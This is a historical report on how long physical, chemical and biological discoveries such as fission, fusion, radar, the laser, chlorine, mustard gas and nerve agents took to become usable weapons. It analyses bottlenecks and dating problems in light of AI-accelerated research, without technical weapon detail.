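# How fast newly discovered physical or biological mechanisms have become weapons

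## What counts as a discovery, a weapon and a bottleneck

Many weapons use a physical, chemical or biological mechanism that scientists discovered before anyone made a weapon from it. Nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei, is one such mechanism, and the toxicity of a chemical compound is another. The interval between the discovery of a mechanism and a usable weapon has varied a good deal. Two German chemists split uranium nuclei in December 1938, and an American bomb destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945. Radar, a military technology though not a weapon, took far longer. An inventor showed in 1904 that reflected radio waves could detect objects, and Britain had a working air defence built on the effect by September 1939. The dates for both come from *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015), a study of radar and the atomic bomb by the Office of the Secretary of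 Defense. The interval matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because AI that speeds up research can shorten only the parts of the interval spent on research.

### Five stages

The path from mechanism to weapon has five stages. Scientists discover the mechanism. Someone recognises a military use for it. A government decides to fund the work. Engineers develop a first working device. Finally, factories produce the weapon and armed forces field it, which includes training crews and learning how to fight with it.

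Radar shows why the stages should be kept separate. In 1904 the German inventor Christian Hülsmeyer already had a working device, which he offered to shipping lines as a way to prevent collisions. Their representatives were impressed but bought nothing, because capital was scarce and ships could already communicate by wireless. The German and American prototypes of 1939 were better than almost all the British sets. Britain still finished the fifth stage first because, of the three countries, only Britain had built an organisation that passed radar reports to fighter aircraft fast enough to intercept bombers.

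The sequence is an old simplification. *Invention Diffusion and Linear Models of Innovation* (Godin, 2013) traces the habit of describing innovation as a series of steps to a dispute among anthropologists over whether invention or diffusion did more to change cultures, which ended with them placing one after the other. In real programmes the stages overlap. *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) traced 20 American weapon systems and other major military equipment back to 710 "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work that first tested it. About 41 percent of the events behind the Lance missile, and 60 percent of those behind Minuteman II, came after development of the missile had begun. The start of a stage can therefore be dated more often than its end.

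### When the clock starts

An unexpected effect also has no single discovery date. Kuhn (1962), in *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, used oxygen as his main example. Joseph Priestley collected the gas in 1774 and thought it was nitrous oxide, then a year later thought it was a kind of common air. By 1777 Antoine Lavoisier had recognised it as a distinct gas, though he explained it with ideas that chemists later gave up. Kuhn dated the discovery only to between 1774 and 1777, because a discovery requires people to see both that something exists and what it is. He used the same reasoning to date the discovery of X-rays to a range of seven weeks at the end of 1895.

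In *Scientific Discovery*, Schindler defends this view and develops a distinction Kuhn made elsewhere, between effects that people observe before they understand them and effects that theory predicts. Predicted effects are easier to date. Physicists had described the Higgs boson, a fundamental particle, decades before experiments found signs of a matching particle in July 2012, though even then they needed most of another year to say with confidence what they had found.

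Fission is one of the awkward cases, because its interval varies severalfold with the choice of starting point. The bombing of Hiroshima came more than eleven years after experiments first split uranium without anyone noticing, about six and a half years after the discovery was published, and about three and a half years after President Roosevelt approved a weapons programme in January 1942.

Each interval starts at the discovery date, when someone first showed or published the mechanism. An effect that nobody has recognised does not qualify, because nobody could have acted on it. The date when someone saw a military use is recorded separately and marks the second stage. A drawback of starting this early is that radar's interval, counted from Hülsmeyer's 1904 demonstration, is 35 years, although for much of that time nobody was trying to build an air defence. But starting at the funding decision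 would leave out the years when a known effect went unused, which faster research might also shorten. Where historians can defend only a range of dates, this report uses the range.

### When the clock stops

The end date is at least as hard to define, and scholars of nuclear weapons have argued about it most. *When Does a State Become a “Nuclear Weapon State”?* (Hymans, 2010) compares two markers. The older is a state's first nuclear test. The newer is the point when it has enough fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb consumes, for one weapon.

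Hymans found the newer marker, possession of the material for a bomb, much worse than the older one. In November 1993, American intelligence concluded that North Korea already had one or two nuclear weapons, reasoning that it had the material. When North Korea first tested a device thirteen years later, in 2006, the explosion was so weak that Hymans counted the test as a failure and the country as still without a bomb. Material is also a poor guide to the number of weapons. Open Nuclear Network (2026) warns that estimates from production capacity alone can overstate how many weapons a state means to field. The dispute continues over Iran, which a former American energy secretary, quoted by Levite and Dalton in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, called a "threshold state", one that has the capabilities for a weapon but perhaps not the weapon itself.

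Tests are also an unreliable marker of when a country has a weapon. The United States used the Hiroshima design without testing it first, while India tested a device in 1974 and then held back from making weapons. Jo and Gartzke (2006), in *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"*, a dataset of national programmes, count India as a nuclear state from 1988, when it had components ready for quick assembly. Hymans, who was asking when India had an operational force, judged that it still needed at least a year's work after its tests of May 1998. The defensible end dates for India therefore span about twenty-five years.

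First use is no better as a general marker, because it depends on whether there is a war and what leaders choose to do in it. A state can stockpile a weapon for decades and never use it.

The interval therefore ends with a usable weapon, not a test or a prototype. A weapon is usable once armed forces could use it in quantity and with some reliability. This is the hardest end date to find in the record, and sometimes only a test date exists. Using the test date usually makes the interval look shorter than it was.

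### Classes of bottleneck

A bottleneck is the obstacle that determined how long a stage took, so removing it would have shortened the interval. Most obstacles in the history of weapons fall into seven classes.

| Class | What holds the work up |
|---|---|
| Missing theory | Nobody understands the effect well enough to judge whether a weapon is possible |
| Materials | Builders cannot get a substance or component that they need |
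| Tacit knowledge | Builders lack skill that people gain by practice and pass on in person, and that documents do not fully carry |
| Industrial scale | A sample works, but the plant, labour and supply for military quantities do not exist |
| Testing | Builders cannot yet tell whether the device works reliably |
| Delivery | Nothing can carry the weapon to its target in working order |
| Demand | No political or military leader wants the weapon enough to pay for it, or leaders decide against it |

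Some obstacles fit more than one class, and it helps to ask what would have relieved them. Wartime Germany had thousands of tons of high-grade uranium ore and still never achieved a chain reaction. Bomb-builders lacked a material, enriched uranium, but it was scarce because separating it took enormous plants, so the shortage belongs under industrial scale.

Tacit knowledge is the hardest class to observe. *Project Hindsight* doesn't measure it directly, but found that the transfer of science into technology, and of technology into applications, relied heavily on personal contact. This suggests that tacit knowledge mattered, but contact did more than pass on skill. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering also valued it because scientists learned through it which problems engineers had.

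Demand belongs on the list because writers on the subject tend to consider either the technical factors or the political ones, but not both. Sagan (2010) complained that political scientists studying how quickly states could get nuclear weapons often ignored basic technical factors, while the technical literature often left out the politics.

### Telling which obstacle set the pace

Large programmes face many obstacles at once, and participants remember most of them as serious. To find out which one mattered for speed, a historian can first look at which parts of the work were waiting for others. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the American bomb laboratory froze the design of its uranium weapon in February 1945 and saw no need to test it before combat. A history from OSTI, the US Department of Energy's office for scientific information, records that the last uranium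 part reached the Pacific island of Tinian on the night of 28–29 July, and that the bomb was ready by 1 August. The finished design apparently waited over five months for material.

When two tasks run side by side, the stage lasts as long as the slower one; when one must follow the other, their times add up. Finishing the design three months sooner would therefore have saved nothing, while delivering the uranium three months sooner might have saved up to three months, though only if no other obstacle then caused a delay. Hymans argues that American scientists and leaders would not have believed they had a usable bomb without the 16 July test of the other, plutonium design. If he is right, uranium in April would have brought the weapon forward by about two weeks.

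A second method is to find a time when one obstacle disappeared and check whether the pace changed. Japan's wartime radar is one such case, and it also shows how loosely the label "most important" is used. The Office of the Secretary of Defense, citing American post-war assessments, says the most important reason for Japan's lag was the high command's failure to see what radar was for. Two pages later it calls rivalry between the army and navy the most significant factor. The Japanese navy was indifferent to radar until October 1942, when an American squadron with radar surprised a Japanese one without it. Yet at the end of the war Japanese radar was only about as advanced as British radar had been in 1940. By one estimate Japan had only 5 to 10 percent of the research staff that the United States thought necessary for a full programme. Its electronics industry was also small, and bombing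 made matters worse. Lack of demand was probably the main bottleneck until late 1942, and shortages of staff and factory capacity probably were after that. Rivalry between the services wasted both staff and factory capacity throughout, so it is a poor explanation for why the pace did or did not change.

A third method is to compare countries. In the winter of 1941–42, the German and American bomb efforts had spent nearly equal sums and had similar scientific results, but a year later Germany was hopelessly behind. Missing theory can hardly explain the gap, since the two knew about the same amount at the start. However, the comparison does not cleanly separate industrial scale from demand, because Germany lacked the resources for a huge plant in the middle of a long war and its leaders also had little interest in finding them.

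Managers' beliefs at the time are weaker evidence than any of this. In at least three of the *Hindsight* cases (the Bullpup and Lance missiles and the C-141 transport aircraft), development began after assurances that all the necessary knowledge was available, but the later trace of events showed that some of it was missing.

### Kinds of evidence, and their gaps

Dated case histories, which historians build from scientific papers, patents and declassified files, can show the order of events and which steps were held up by others. They are too few to give a typical interval. Statistical studies of many inventions can give one, but they provide little detail about each case. Later builders, the states or groups that make a kind of weapon after others have shown that it works, help to separate the time needed for finding out from the time needed for building. Controlled tests of AI measure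 uplift, which is how much more people achieve with AI than without it. These tests cover tasks short enough to fit into an experiment, which may not be the tasks that were slow. Forecasts combine all this evidence with the forecasters' judgement.

Two biases affect the historical part. The first is that famous successes are overrepresented. The *Hindsight* teams began with finished systems and worked backwards, so they studied only successes. They conceded that failures are very hard even to define. The Navaho missile, for example, never entered service but was still a rich source of useful technology. Their tracing was fairly consistent. When two teams studied the same torpedo separately, one found almost 40 percent more events than the other, and its list included about 90 percent of the other's. But tracing successes, however carefully, cannot show how many discoveries led nowhere or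 have not led anywhere yet. The latter are censored cases, meaning that only a lower bound on the interval is known, and leaving them out makes the typical interval look too short. The best-known successes also happened in unusual circumstances. Participants in the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, thought that the country could never have built the bomb in peacetime, given the usual congressional limits on spending.

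Secrecy is the other source of bias. Jo and Gartzke date the start of a programme to the year in which a country's highest decision-maker authorised it, which is clear when the order is public. Undeclared programmes leave little clear information, so for these they use the year in which nuclear activity visibly increased. Even careful coders make mistakes with such cases. Their entry for Yugoslavia gives 1948 in the heading and 1953 in the text, and they leave out Egypt, which another scholar's list counts as having tried and given up. An outsider who notices a hidden programme late will date its start too late, and one who infers a weapon from a stock of material will date the weapon too early. Both errors make the work look faster than it was. If a state keeps a finished weapon secret, the work can look slower than it was, and the end date is open to dispute. Jo and Gartzke count Israel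 as a nuclear state from 1966, when it had the necessary components ready to assemble. They note that the historian Avner Cohen, who interviewed key people in the programme, put the first device in 1967 and deployment in 1969.

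## Dated histories of weapons from physics

Nuclear fission, nuclear fusion, radar and the laser are documented well enough that historians can date most of their stages to within a year or two. Fission took about six and a half years to become a usable weapon, while laser beams that destroy their targets took more than fifty. Because the obstacles differed, money and wartime urgency sped up some of this work a great deal and some of it hardly at all.

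### Nuclear fission

Physicists saw a military use for fission almost at once. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and considered that it might make a bomb, although nobody then knew of a nucleus that would sustain one. The British War Office turned down his patents in 1935. According to a chronology by the Atomic Heritage Foundation, news of fission reached Szilard in mid-January 1939, less than a month after Otto Hahn submitted the paper that reported it. He realised immediately that splitting nuclei should release the spare neutrons a chain reaction needs. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the American bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, heard the news on 29 January and thought of a bomb within a few minutes.

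Persuading a government to pay took three years. The US Navy's research laboratory gave $1,500 in 1939. President Roosevelt's new Uranium Committee approved $6,000 that October and released it the following March. In July 1940 its chairman, Lyman Briggs, asked for $140,000 and got $40,000, and the contract followed in November. Briggs had also decided in April to postpone research on the kind of fission a bomb needs until some small laboratory experiments were finished, although the two could have been done at the same time.

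The impetus came from Britain, where Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees at the University of Birmingham, calculated in early 1940 that a bomb would need far less uranium than physicists had assumed. They were free to work on uranium because the authorities considered them a security risk and kept them out of radar research. A British government committee, code-named MAUD, followed up on their work and approved its final report on 15 July 1941, judging that a bomb could be built in time to affect the war. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, Briggs locked the British papers in his safe and showed them to nobody, which the physicist Mark Oliphant discovered when he flew to the United States in August.

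Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, took the British findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941. Roosevelt allowed research but not production, and sent a handwritten go-ahead on 19 January 1942. The Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* says that money had been short and nobody had set a deadline, but by that spring there was plenty of money and too little time. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in a general history of the Manhattan Project, puts all American government spending on fission from 1939 to 1941 at about $15 million, an amount the Army spent every six days in 1944.

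The length of the story depends on where one starts it.

| Starting point | Date | Years to Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|
| Hahn submits the paper reporting the discovery | 21 December 1938 | 6.6 |
| MAUD Committee approves its final report | 15 July 1941 | 4.1 |
| Roosevelt gives his go-ahead | 19 January 1942 | 3.5 |
| Army formally sets up the Manhattan Engineer District | 13 August 1942 | 3.0 |

Sources disagree even on the last date, the creation of the District. The National Park Service gives 13 August 1942, while the Office of the Secretary of Defense gives "early 1942". The choice of start date also affects what the project seems to have been for. Wellerstein points out that officials sometimes had reason to stress continuity with the earlier research, because the fear of a Nazi bomb that motivated it justified the project more easily than later motives did.

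Only the first three and a half years or so consisted mainly of research and persuasion, and they could have gone faster. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) argues that a well-funded and well-organised programme might have done the groundwork in much less time, and notes that Frisch and Peierls apparently wrote their memorandum in a few days. But the memorandum was a calculation, and some of the groundwork was experimental. Chemists at Berkeley identified plutonium only in February 1941, and a Columbia University group first measured any enrichment of uranium by its chosen method that November. Any estimate of the time better funding would have saved is a guess. A year seems plausible, but saving two would have required a government to act on the Frisch–Peierls estimate as soon as it existed.

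After mid-1942 the pace depended on industrial scale. Oppenheimer told Congress that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb" (quoted in Wellerstein, 2013, *The price of the Manhattan Project*). Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts total spending to the end of 1945 at about $1.9 billion, of which 84 percent went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, the two sites that produced uranium and plutonium, and 4 percent went to Los Alamos. Nearly three quarters of all the money apparently went to building and equipping the sites, and about a quarter to running them (Wellerstein, 2013).

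The plants accounted for a large share of the cost, and the dates suggest that they also accounted for a large share of the delay. The Army began acquiring land at Hanford in February 1943, the first reactor there started up in late September 1944, and plutonium was on its way to Los Alamos around February 1945. At Oak Ridge, trouble making one component kept the largest plant from starting until January 1945. In May 1942, Oppenheimer had estimated that six good physicists could work out most of the details of a bomb in six months. He was too optimistic about the physics, and physicists alone could not have built the plants.

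Money and parallel effort shortened this stage. In May 1942 James Conant, Bush's deputy, argued for pursuing all five candidate ways of making bomb material at once, because duplication would save time, whatever it cost. That November the project's leaders decided to skip pilot plants and go straight from the laboratory to full-size factories. They later dropped one method, and they combined three of the others to enrich uranium because none was sufficient alone. If they had chosen a single method in 1942, they probably would not have had a uranium bomb in August 1945.

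Few governments could commit resources on that scale, even in wartime. Wellerstein cites an estimate that in 1943 the project was using more than half of the Army's construction labour and steel. The schedule slipped even so. In June 1942 Bush and Conant reported that they expected weapons by 1944, but by December they had moved the date to the first half of 1945. According to Wellerstein, no country has ever built a bomb faster than the project did in its three years of all-out work, and a few more months' delay could easily have meant no bomb before the war ended.

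Germany did not start a bomb programme in the same years, and historians disagree about why. Wellerstein thinks the Germans understood well enough that a bomb was possible but decided in early 1942 that it would cost too much and come too late. He notes that their estimate of the uranium needed was closer to the truth than the optimistic one by Frisch and Peierls that got the Allied programme going. Popp and colleagues reply that German scientists never properly understood how a bomb would work and that nobody asked them to find out. If they are right, missing theory explains more of the German delay than the comparison of budgets suggests. The two accounts are compatible on timing. Popp and colleagues assume a bomb would take three years to build and conclude that Germany would have had to start by about mid-1940 to have even a small chance of a few bombs in 1944.

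August 1945 is also an early end date if a weapon must exist in quantity to count as usable. The Manhattan Project had built only three bombs by then and expected about a dozen by the end of the year. In mid-1948, the United States had about 50 bombs but not enough trained teams to assemble them, according to the Defense Special Weapons Agency's *The First 50 Years of National Service* (1997).

### The thermonuclear bomb

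A thermonuclear or hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusion, the joining of light nuclei, and needs a fission bomb to start the fusion. Physicists discovered fusion before fission. In 1934, a group at Cambridge observed fusion between nuclei of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. In 1938, Arthur Ruhlig at the University of Michigan reported signs of a much more likely reaction, between deuterium and the still heavier tritium. In *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), Chadwick, Hale and colleagues found no later paper that cited him for it. They think his result still reached the bomb-builders by word of mouth, because the bomb-builder Emil Konopinski recalled in 1986 that he had known of it from pre-war work.

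The idea of using fusion as a weapon dates from 1941, before there was a fission bomb to set off the reaction. Tokutaro Hagiwara proposed it in a lecture in Kyoto in May, and Enrico Fermi suggested it to Edward Teller in New York that September. By July 1942, a group of theorists meeting under Oppenheimer at Berkeley was confident enough to report "one method that can be guaranteed to work". The first test took place ten years later, in 1952.

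For part of that decade, fission took priority for people and reactors. Tritium was extremely scarce. A new way to produce it became possible in December 1942, but Chadwick and colleagues say it took two years to put into practice because plutonium came first. In 1945–46, a group at Los Alamos made the first measurements of how readily deuterium and tritium fuse at the relevant energies. They found the reaction a hundred times more likely than fusion of deuterium alone, and one of the experimenters remembered thinking that the equipment had broken down.

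The larger problem was that the design everyone was working on looked unlikely to work, and nobody could prove whether it would. Teller's group tried to settle the question with hand calculations during the war and found this far harder than expected. In 1945 and 1946 they ran a simplified version of the calculation on ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, and learned little. Fitzpatrick, in *Teller's Technical Nemeses*, argues that computing was the bottleneck. The mathematician John von Neumann estimated that the full calculation would take 100 people four years by hand, and the new computers Los Alamos was waiting for were well behind schedule. In May 1950 Teller complained to von Neumann of the laboratory's "phenomenal ignorance" about the weapon.

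President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead in January 1950, four months after the United States detected the first Soviet atomic test. The order did not help much at first. A witness in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, the record of a government security hearing, said that there was no clear technical programme to follow and that new calculations had undermined the optimism of the previous autumn. He said that more people could not have brought more progress between January 1950 and early 1951.

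A new idea changed this early in 1951. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam proposed a different arrangement, which Fitzpatrick dates to January and the American Nuclear Society's *The spark of the Super* dates to February. Teller added a second essential part, and the two wrote it up in a report dated 9 March. After that, extra effort did help. A second group at Princeton took on some of the calculations, and Los Alamos finished its own computer in the spring of 1952. On 1 November, less than twenty months after the report, the laboratory set off a device that yielded 10.4 megatons.

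The device, which weighed 82 tons according to *John Ward* (2020), a memoir of a British physicist, was not a weapon. Tests in the spring of 1954 showed that bombs of similar power could be small enough for aircraft and missiles. The interval therefore ends in 1954 at the earliest, twenty years after the discovery of fusion and about thirteen after Fermi's suggestion.

Fitzpatrick's own evidence suggests that missing theory, and not only slow computers, was an obstacle. The 1951 design was easier to calculate, and nobody ran the full calculation for the old one until the late 1960s, long after it had ceased to matter. But slow computing probably delayed the idea for the new design, because supporters of the old one had little reason to look for another until someone could show that it failed. Ulam and a colleague did a simplified version of the calculation by hand in 1950, the results looked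 bad, and Ulam had his new idea within about a year. Faster computers in 1946 might have revealed the problem four years earlier, but it is impossible to know whether the new idea would have followed as quickly.

### Radar and the cavity magnetron

The long delay in developing radar came before any government wanted it. After Hülsmeyer's demonstration in 1904, the next serious chance came in 1922, when A. Hoyt Taylor and Leo Young of the US Naval Research Laboratory got intriguing results in detecting objects by radio. The Navy Department doubted the method would work on moving ships and paid little attention. By the early 1930s, Germany, Britain, the United States and Japan were all working on radio detection.

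Four countries developed radar at about the same time, which suggests common causes. Bombers had become a threat worth detecting, and radio components had improved, though not everyone thought they had improved enough. In 1934 the head of a laboratory at the German firm Telefunken refused to join the navy's project because he thought it needed technology that was years away. Lack of demand therefore doesn't fully explain the thirty-year delay before 1934, since a government that wanted an air defence in 1910 could not have built one with radar.

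Once the British government wanted radar, the first steps took weeks. A committee under the chemist Henry Tizard met on 28 January 1935 to look for ways of detecting bombers. One suggestion was a radio death ray, but Robert Watson Watt, who ran a government radio laboratory, established that it would need too much power. He asked his staff what else might be useful, and they remembered that Post Office engineers had noticed aircraft reflecting radio signals. His colleague Arnold Wilkins wrote a proposal dated 12 February, a trial succeeded before the end of the month, and the Air Ministry immediately provided £12,300. In December the Treasury paid for five stations.

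The network was ready in September 1939, four and a half years after the trial, with 18 stations and £10 million in contracts. Much of that time went into learning how to use the information. In August 1936 the Royal Air Force began exercises at Biggin Hill, an airfield near London, to test how well controllers on the ground could direct fighters with the help of radar. It planned for the exercises to last a few months, but they took two years because the procedures for sorting contradictory reports, plotting tracks and passing orders all proved inadequate. Observers were still correcting these procedures in the summer of 1939. Of the seven classes of bottleneck, testing fits best, though the air force was testing an organisation more than a device.

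Two later episodes show the same thing. American radar operators on Oahu tracked the Japanese aircraft approaching Pearl Harbor for almost half an hour, but only two people were on duty at the centre that should have acted on the report, and the senior one mistook the aircraft for American bombers. Britain needed radar in its fighters and new ground stations to defend against night raids, and neither was ready when the Germans switched to night bombing in September 1940. In January 1941 the RAF flew 198 sorties for each German aircraft it shot down at night. With the new equipment and methods, the figure fell to 47 by the middle of the year, about four years after work on airborne radar had begun.

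The cavity magnetron reached military use much faster. Two physicists at Birmingham built this small device in early 1940, and it produced powerful radio waves only centimetres long. Such short waves gave radar a sharper picture and allowed sets small enough for aircraft. American researchers had been trying to build centimetre radar but could not get enough power. German researchers had the same problem and were short of staff, and they officially gave up on the shorter waves in January 1939.

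Tizard took a magnetron to the United States in September 1940. Within a month the Americans had reorganised their radar research around it, and a new laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology produced 150 different radar systems during the war. American submarines were getting centimetre sets in large numbers in 1942, and British bombers used one to find their targets in early 1943. These uses came two to three years after the first magnetron.

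The comparison with Chain Home, the British early-warning network, is a little unfair because the magnetron was a component, not a newly discovered effect. It supplied the one thing missing from a system that already had operators, control rooms, factories and customers. When a system lacks only one part, a single invention can be enough to complete it.

### The laser

Theodore Maiman operated the first laser at Hughes Research Laboratories in California in May 1960. In 1959 ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had already given a small company about $1 million to develop a laser, and by the early 1960s the agency was studying lasers as a defence against missiles.

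The laser's first use in weapons was to guide bombs. An aircrew can mark a target with a laser beam, and a bomb with a suitable sensor steers towards the reflected light. The US Air Force paid for development in the mid-1960s and tried the bombs in combat in Vietnam in 1968, 8 years after the first laser was built. It was dropping them by the thousand in 1972, after about 12 years. That year they brought down the Thanh Hoa bridge, which years of ordinary bombing had failed to destroy.

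Destroying a target with the beam itself has taken far longer, and neither a lack of interest nor, for most of the period, a lack of money explains the delay. The US Air Force shot down a drone with a laser in 1973 and air-to-air missiles in 1983. In 2010 a laser aboard a converted Boeing 747 destroyed a ballistic missile in a test, but the Pentagon cancelled the programme soon afterwards as impractical. These devices worked, but forces could not field them in numbers because high-power lasers were large and awkward, and because air, dust and weather weaken a beam on its way to the target.

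Part of the remedy came from manufacturers, which had developed compact, efficient lasers for cutting and welding metal. The US Navy adapted some of them for a prototype that it put on the transport ship USS *Ponce* in 2014, with permission to use it in self-defence. Israel's defence ministry delivered the first Iron Beam, a laser meant to shoot down rockets, mortar shells and drones, to the country's armed forces at the end of December 2025. Britain plans to put its DragonFire laser on a destroyer in 2027. The interval is therefore 54 years if it ends with the *Ponce* prototype and about 65 if it ends with Iron Beam. On a strict reading of "in quantity", the destructive laser had not yet met the criterion at the end of 2025 and is a censored case.

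Both histories start from the same discovery, so the time from discovery to weapon depends on the use as well as the mechanism. Marking a target takes little power because a bomb already in the arsenal does the damage, while a destructive beam has to deliver all the energy itself.

### Where money and urgency helped

| Mechanism and use | Discovery | Military use seen | Major funding | First working device | Usable weapon | Main bottleneck |
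|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | Dec 1938 | Jan 1939 | Jan 1942 | July 1945 | Aug 1945 (6.6 years) | Demand, then industrial scale |
| Thermonuclear bomb | 1934 | 1941 | Jan 1950 | Nov 1952 | 1954 or later (20 years or more) | Missing theory |
| Radar air defence | 1904 | 1922 | 1935 | 1904 for ships, 1934–35 for aircraft | Sept 1939 (35 years) | Demand and materials, then testing |
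| Magnetron radar | 1940 | 1940 | 1940 | 1940 | 1942–43 (2–3 years) | Materials |
| Laser-guided bomb | 1960 | Early 1960s | Mid-1960s | Mid-1960s | 1968–72 (8–12 years) | No single obstacle stands out |
| Destructive laser | 1960 | By the early 1960s | 1960s | 1973 | 2014–25 (54–65 years), if at all | Materials and delivery |

Governments did not have to be at war to develop weapons quickly. Fear of German bombers led Britain to get its radar network working before the war began, though it added more stations afterwards, and the United States developed the hydrogen bomb in competition with the Soviet Union. In both programmes, as in the Manhattan Project, the government was convinced that it had an urgent problem. That conviction shortened the funding stage most. Funding for fission research rose from thousands of dollars to hundreds of millions within about two years, although the underlying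 physics had changed much less.

Money and parallel work shortened the later stages when people knew what to build and could divide up the job. This was true of the factories at Oak Ridge and Hanford, of radar stations and, after March 1951, of the thermonuclear calculations. It was not true of the hydrogen bomb during 1950, because nobody had a design worth dividing the work on. Faster research would have helped most in 1950 and the four or five years before it. It would have done little for Hanford, where construction workers were building reactors to a design that physicists had largely settled.

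Decades of military funding for laser weapons produced steadily better demonstrations, but the compact lasers that made a fielded weapon plausible came largely from civilian manufacturing. More funding in 1970 might have brought these lasers sooner, or it might have gone into larger versions of the machines that proved impractical.

Haste on one project also slowed work on others. The rush to produce plutonium delayed tritium production, and therefore the measurements needed for the hydrogen bomb. In early 1941 the German air force wanted radar for its night fighters. Telefunken proposed a set with a shorter wavelength, but officials said there was no time for experiments. By that summer the firm was flying a prototype that used the older wavelength, but its range was disappointing.

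Histories like these cannot separate causes that arrived together. The Office of the Secretary of Defense concludes from radar and the atomic bomb that central direction, support from senior leaders and close work between scientists and the military all speed up innovation. They may, but the Manhattan Project got all three within about a year, along with a war and a nearly unlimited budget, so that case alone cannot show which of them mattered. German radar is a counterexample, at least for central direction, because rival agencies that barely spoke to each other produced the best radar sets in the world before the war, though not a working air defence.

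Wellerstein calls the wartime bomb improbable because Bush took the matter straight to Roosevelt, who apparently consulted no outside advisers. A more ordinary bureaucracy might well have delayed the programme or never started it. On that view, the interval of 6.6 years was short partly by chance, and a planner who took it as typical would expect the next weapon too soon.

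## Dated histories of chemical and biological weapons

Chemists had known most of the poison gases of the First World War for decades before any army used them, and chlorine for well over a century. Once armies sought gas weapons, the first successful attack came within months. Biological weapons are harder to date. Germany was spreading disease among Allied horses about forty years after scientists first proved that a microbe causes a disease. But historians still dispute whether any state has ever had a biological weapon worth using in battle.

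### Chlorine and mustard gas

The Swedish chemist Carl Scheele discovered chlorine in 1774, according to *A Glance Back* (Richardt and Sabath, 2013), a short history of chemical, biological and nuclear incidents. German troops released the gas against the Allied lines near Ypres, Belgium, on 22 April 1915. The interval was about 141 years, more than twenty times that for the fission bomb.

Very little of that time went into weapons research, although the idea of using poison gas was not new. Poison-filled shells were proposed during the Crimean War of 1853–56, and Germany considered tear gas for military use in 1887. At the Hague Peace Conference in 1899, governments agreed not to use projectiles meant to spread harmful gases. *Gas Warfare*, an article in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, takes this agreement as a sign that they saw such weapons coming. Governments had recognised the military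 use of gas by 1899 at the latest, but did little about it for another fifteen years.

Serious work on chemical weapons began in 1914. The French army tried tear gas that August, with very poor results. In October German artillery fired 3,000 shells containing an irritant at British troops near Neuve-Chapelle, with no visible effect, and a similar attack on the Russians in January also failed. By then the war in the west had settled into trenches, and the German high command was asking for something more lethal. The chemist Fritz Haber suggested chlorine, partly because Germany had plenty of it and was short of artillery shells. The chlorine attack at Ypres came only about half a year after the first German experiments with irritants.

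Germany could move this fast because of its dye industry. A few large firms made almost 90 percent of the world's synthetic dyes, employed many research chemists, and routinely handled toxic substances. The war had cut them off from most of their customers, so their managers were looking for other uses for idle plant. No comparable industry existed in 1774. A general who wanted chlorine in 1800 probably could not have bought enough for a battle, so the early part of the interval belongs under industrial scale.

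Lack of demand explains the later part of the delay, as the British response shows. Britain made about a tenth as much chlorine as Germany, and its army knew so little about the country's chemical industry that it took two months to find a supplier. British troops still made their first gas attack in September 1915, five months after Ypres, with three quarters of the gas their generals had ordered. Since a weak industry delayed Britain by only months, industrial scale can hardly have been the main obstacle in 1905.

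The choice of end date makes little difference to the interval. The attack at Ypres depended on the wind, and the Germans failed to exploit the gap it opened. Both sides gradually turned to methods that relied less on the weather. Requiring a reliable weapon might move the end date from 1915 to 1916, which would lengthen the interval from 141 years to 142.

For mustard gas, the discovery date is uncertain. Chemists first made the compound in 1822, made it again in 1854 and fully identified it in 1886. (Richardt and Sabath credit the 1822 synthesis to Victor Meyer, who was born in 1848, so their dates are probably more reliable than their attributions.) German artillery first used it near Ypres on 12 July 1917, 95 years after the first synthesis and 31 years after the identification. Kuhn's view that a discovery includes knowing what one has found favours the 1886 date. But the mechanism is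 the compound's toxicity, and neither date shows when chemists recognised that.

Armies wanted better gases throughout the First World War, but they first used mustard gas more than two years after chlorine. In the meantime, both sides issued better masks, and Germany introduced two other gases, in December 1915 and May 1916. German companies were making and testing hundreds of compounds. Faster research could have shortened this search, perhaps by a year or more, but not the decades of delay before 1914, when hardly anyone was searching.

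### Nerve agents

Gerhard Schrader, a German chemist at IG Farben, made the first nerve agent, tabun, on 23 December 1936 while looking for an insecticide cheaper than nicotine, according to the University of Birmingham's *Nerve gas*. German law required the discovery to go to the army's chemical weapons section before anyone could patent it, so the military learned of it early. A related and more toxic compound followed in 1938. German factories began producing tabun in 1942, according to the University of Bristol.

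Counted to the point when Germany had a weapon it could have used, the interval was five to eight years, ending between 1942 and 1945. Germany already had almost everything that had been missing for chlorine. The army had a chemical weapons section and experience of gas warfare, the law connected it with industry, and the discoverer's employer knew how to build chemical plants. The case resembles the magnetron, which also reached a customer that was ready for it. The main remaining obstacle was production on an industrial scale, which took even a company that large at least five years to achieve.

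Germany never used its nerve agents. The University of Bristol dates the first use of nerve agents in war to 1984, when Iraq used tabun against Iran, more than 47 years after tabun was discovered. Richardt and Sabath think Egypt in all probability used nerve agents earlier, in the Yemen war of 1963–67. The Red Cross examined victims and bomb fragments from that war and identified mustard gas, but only possibly nerve agents. The evidence for Iraq's use is firmer because a United Nations investigation confirmed it.

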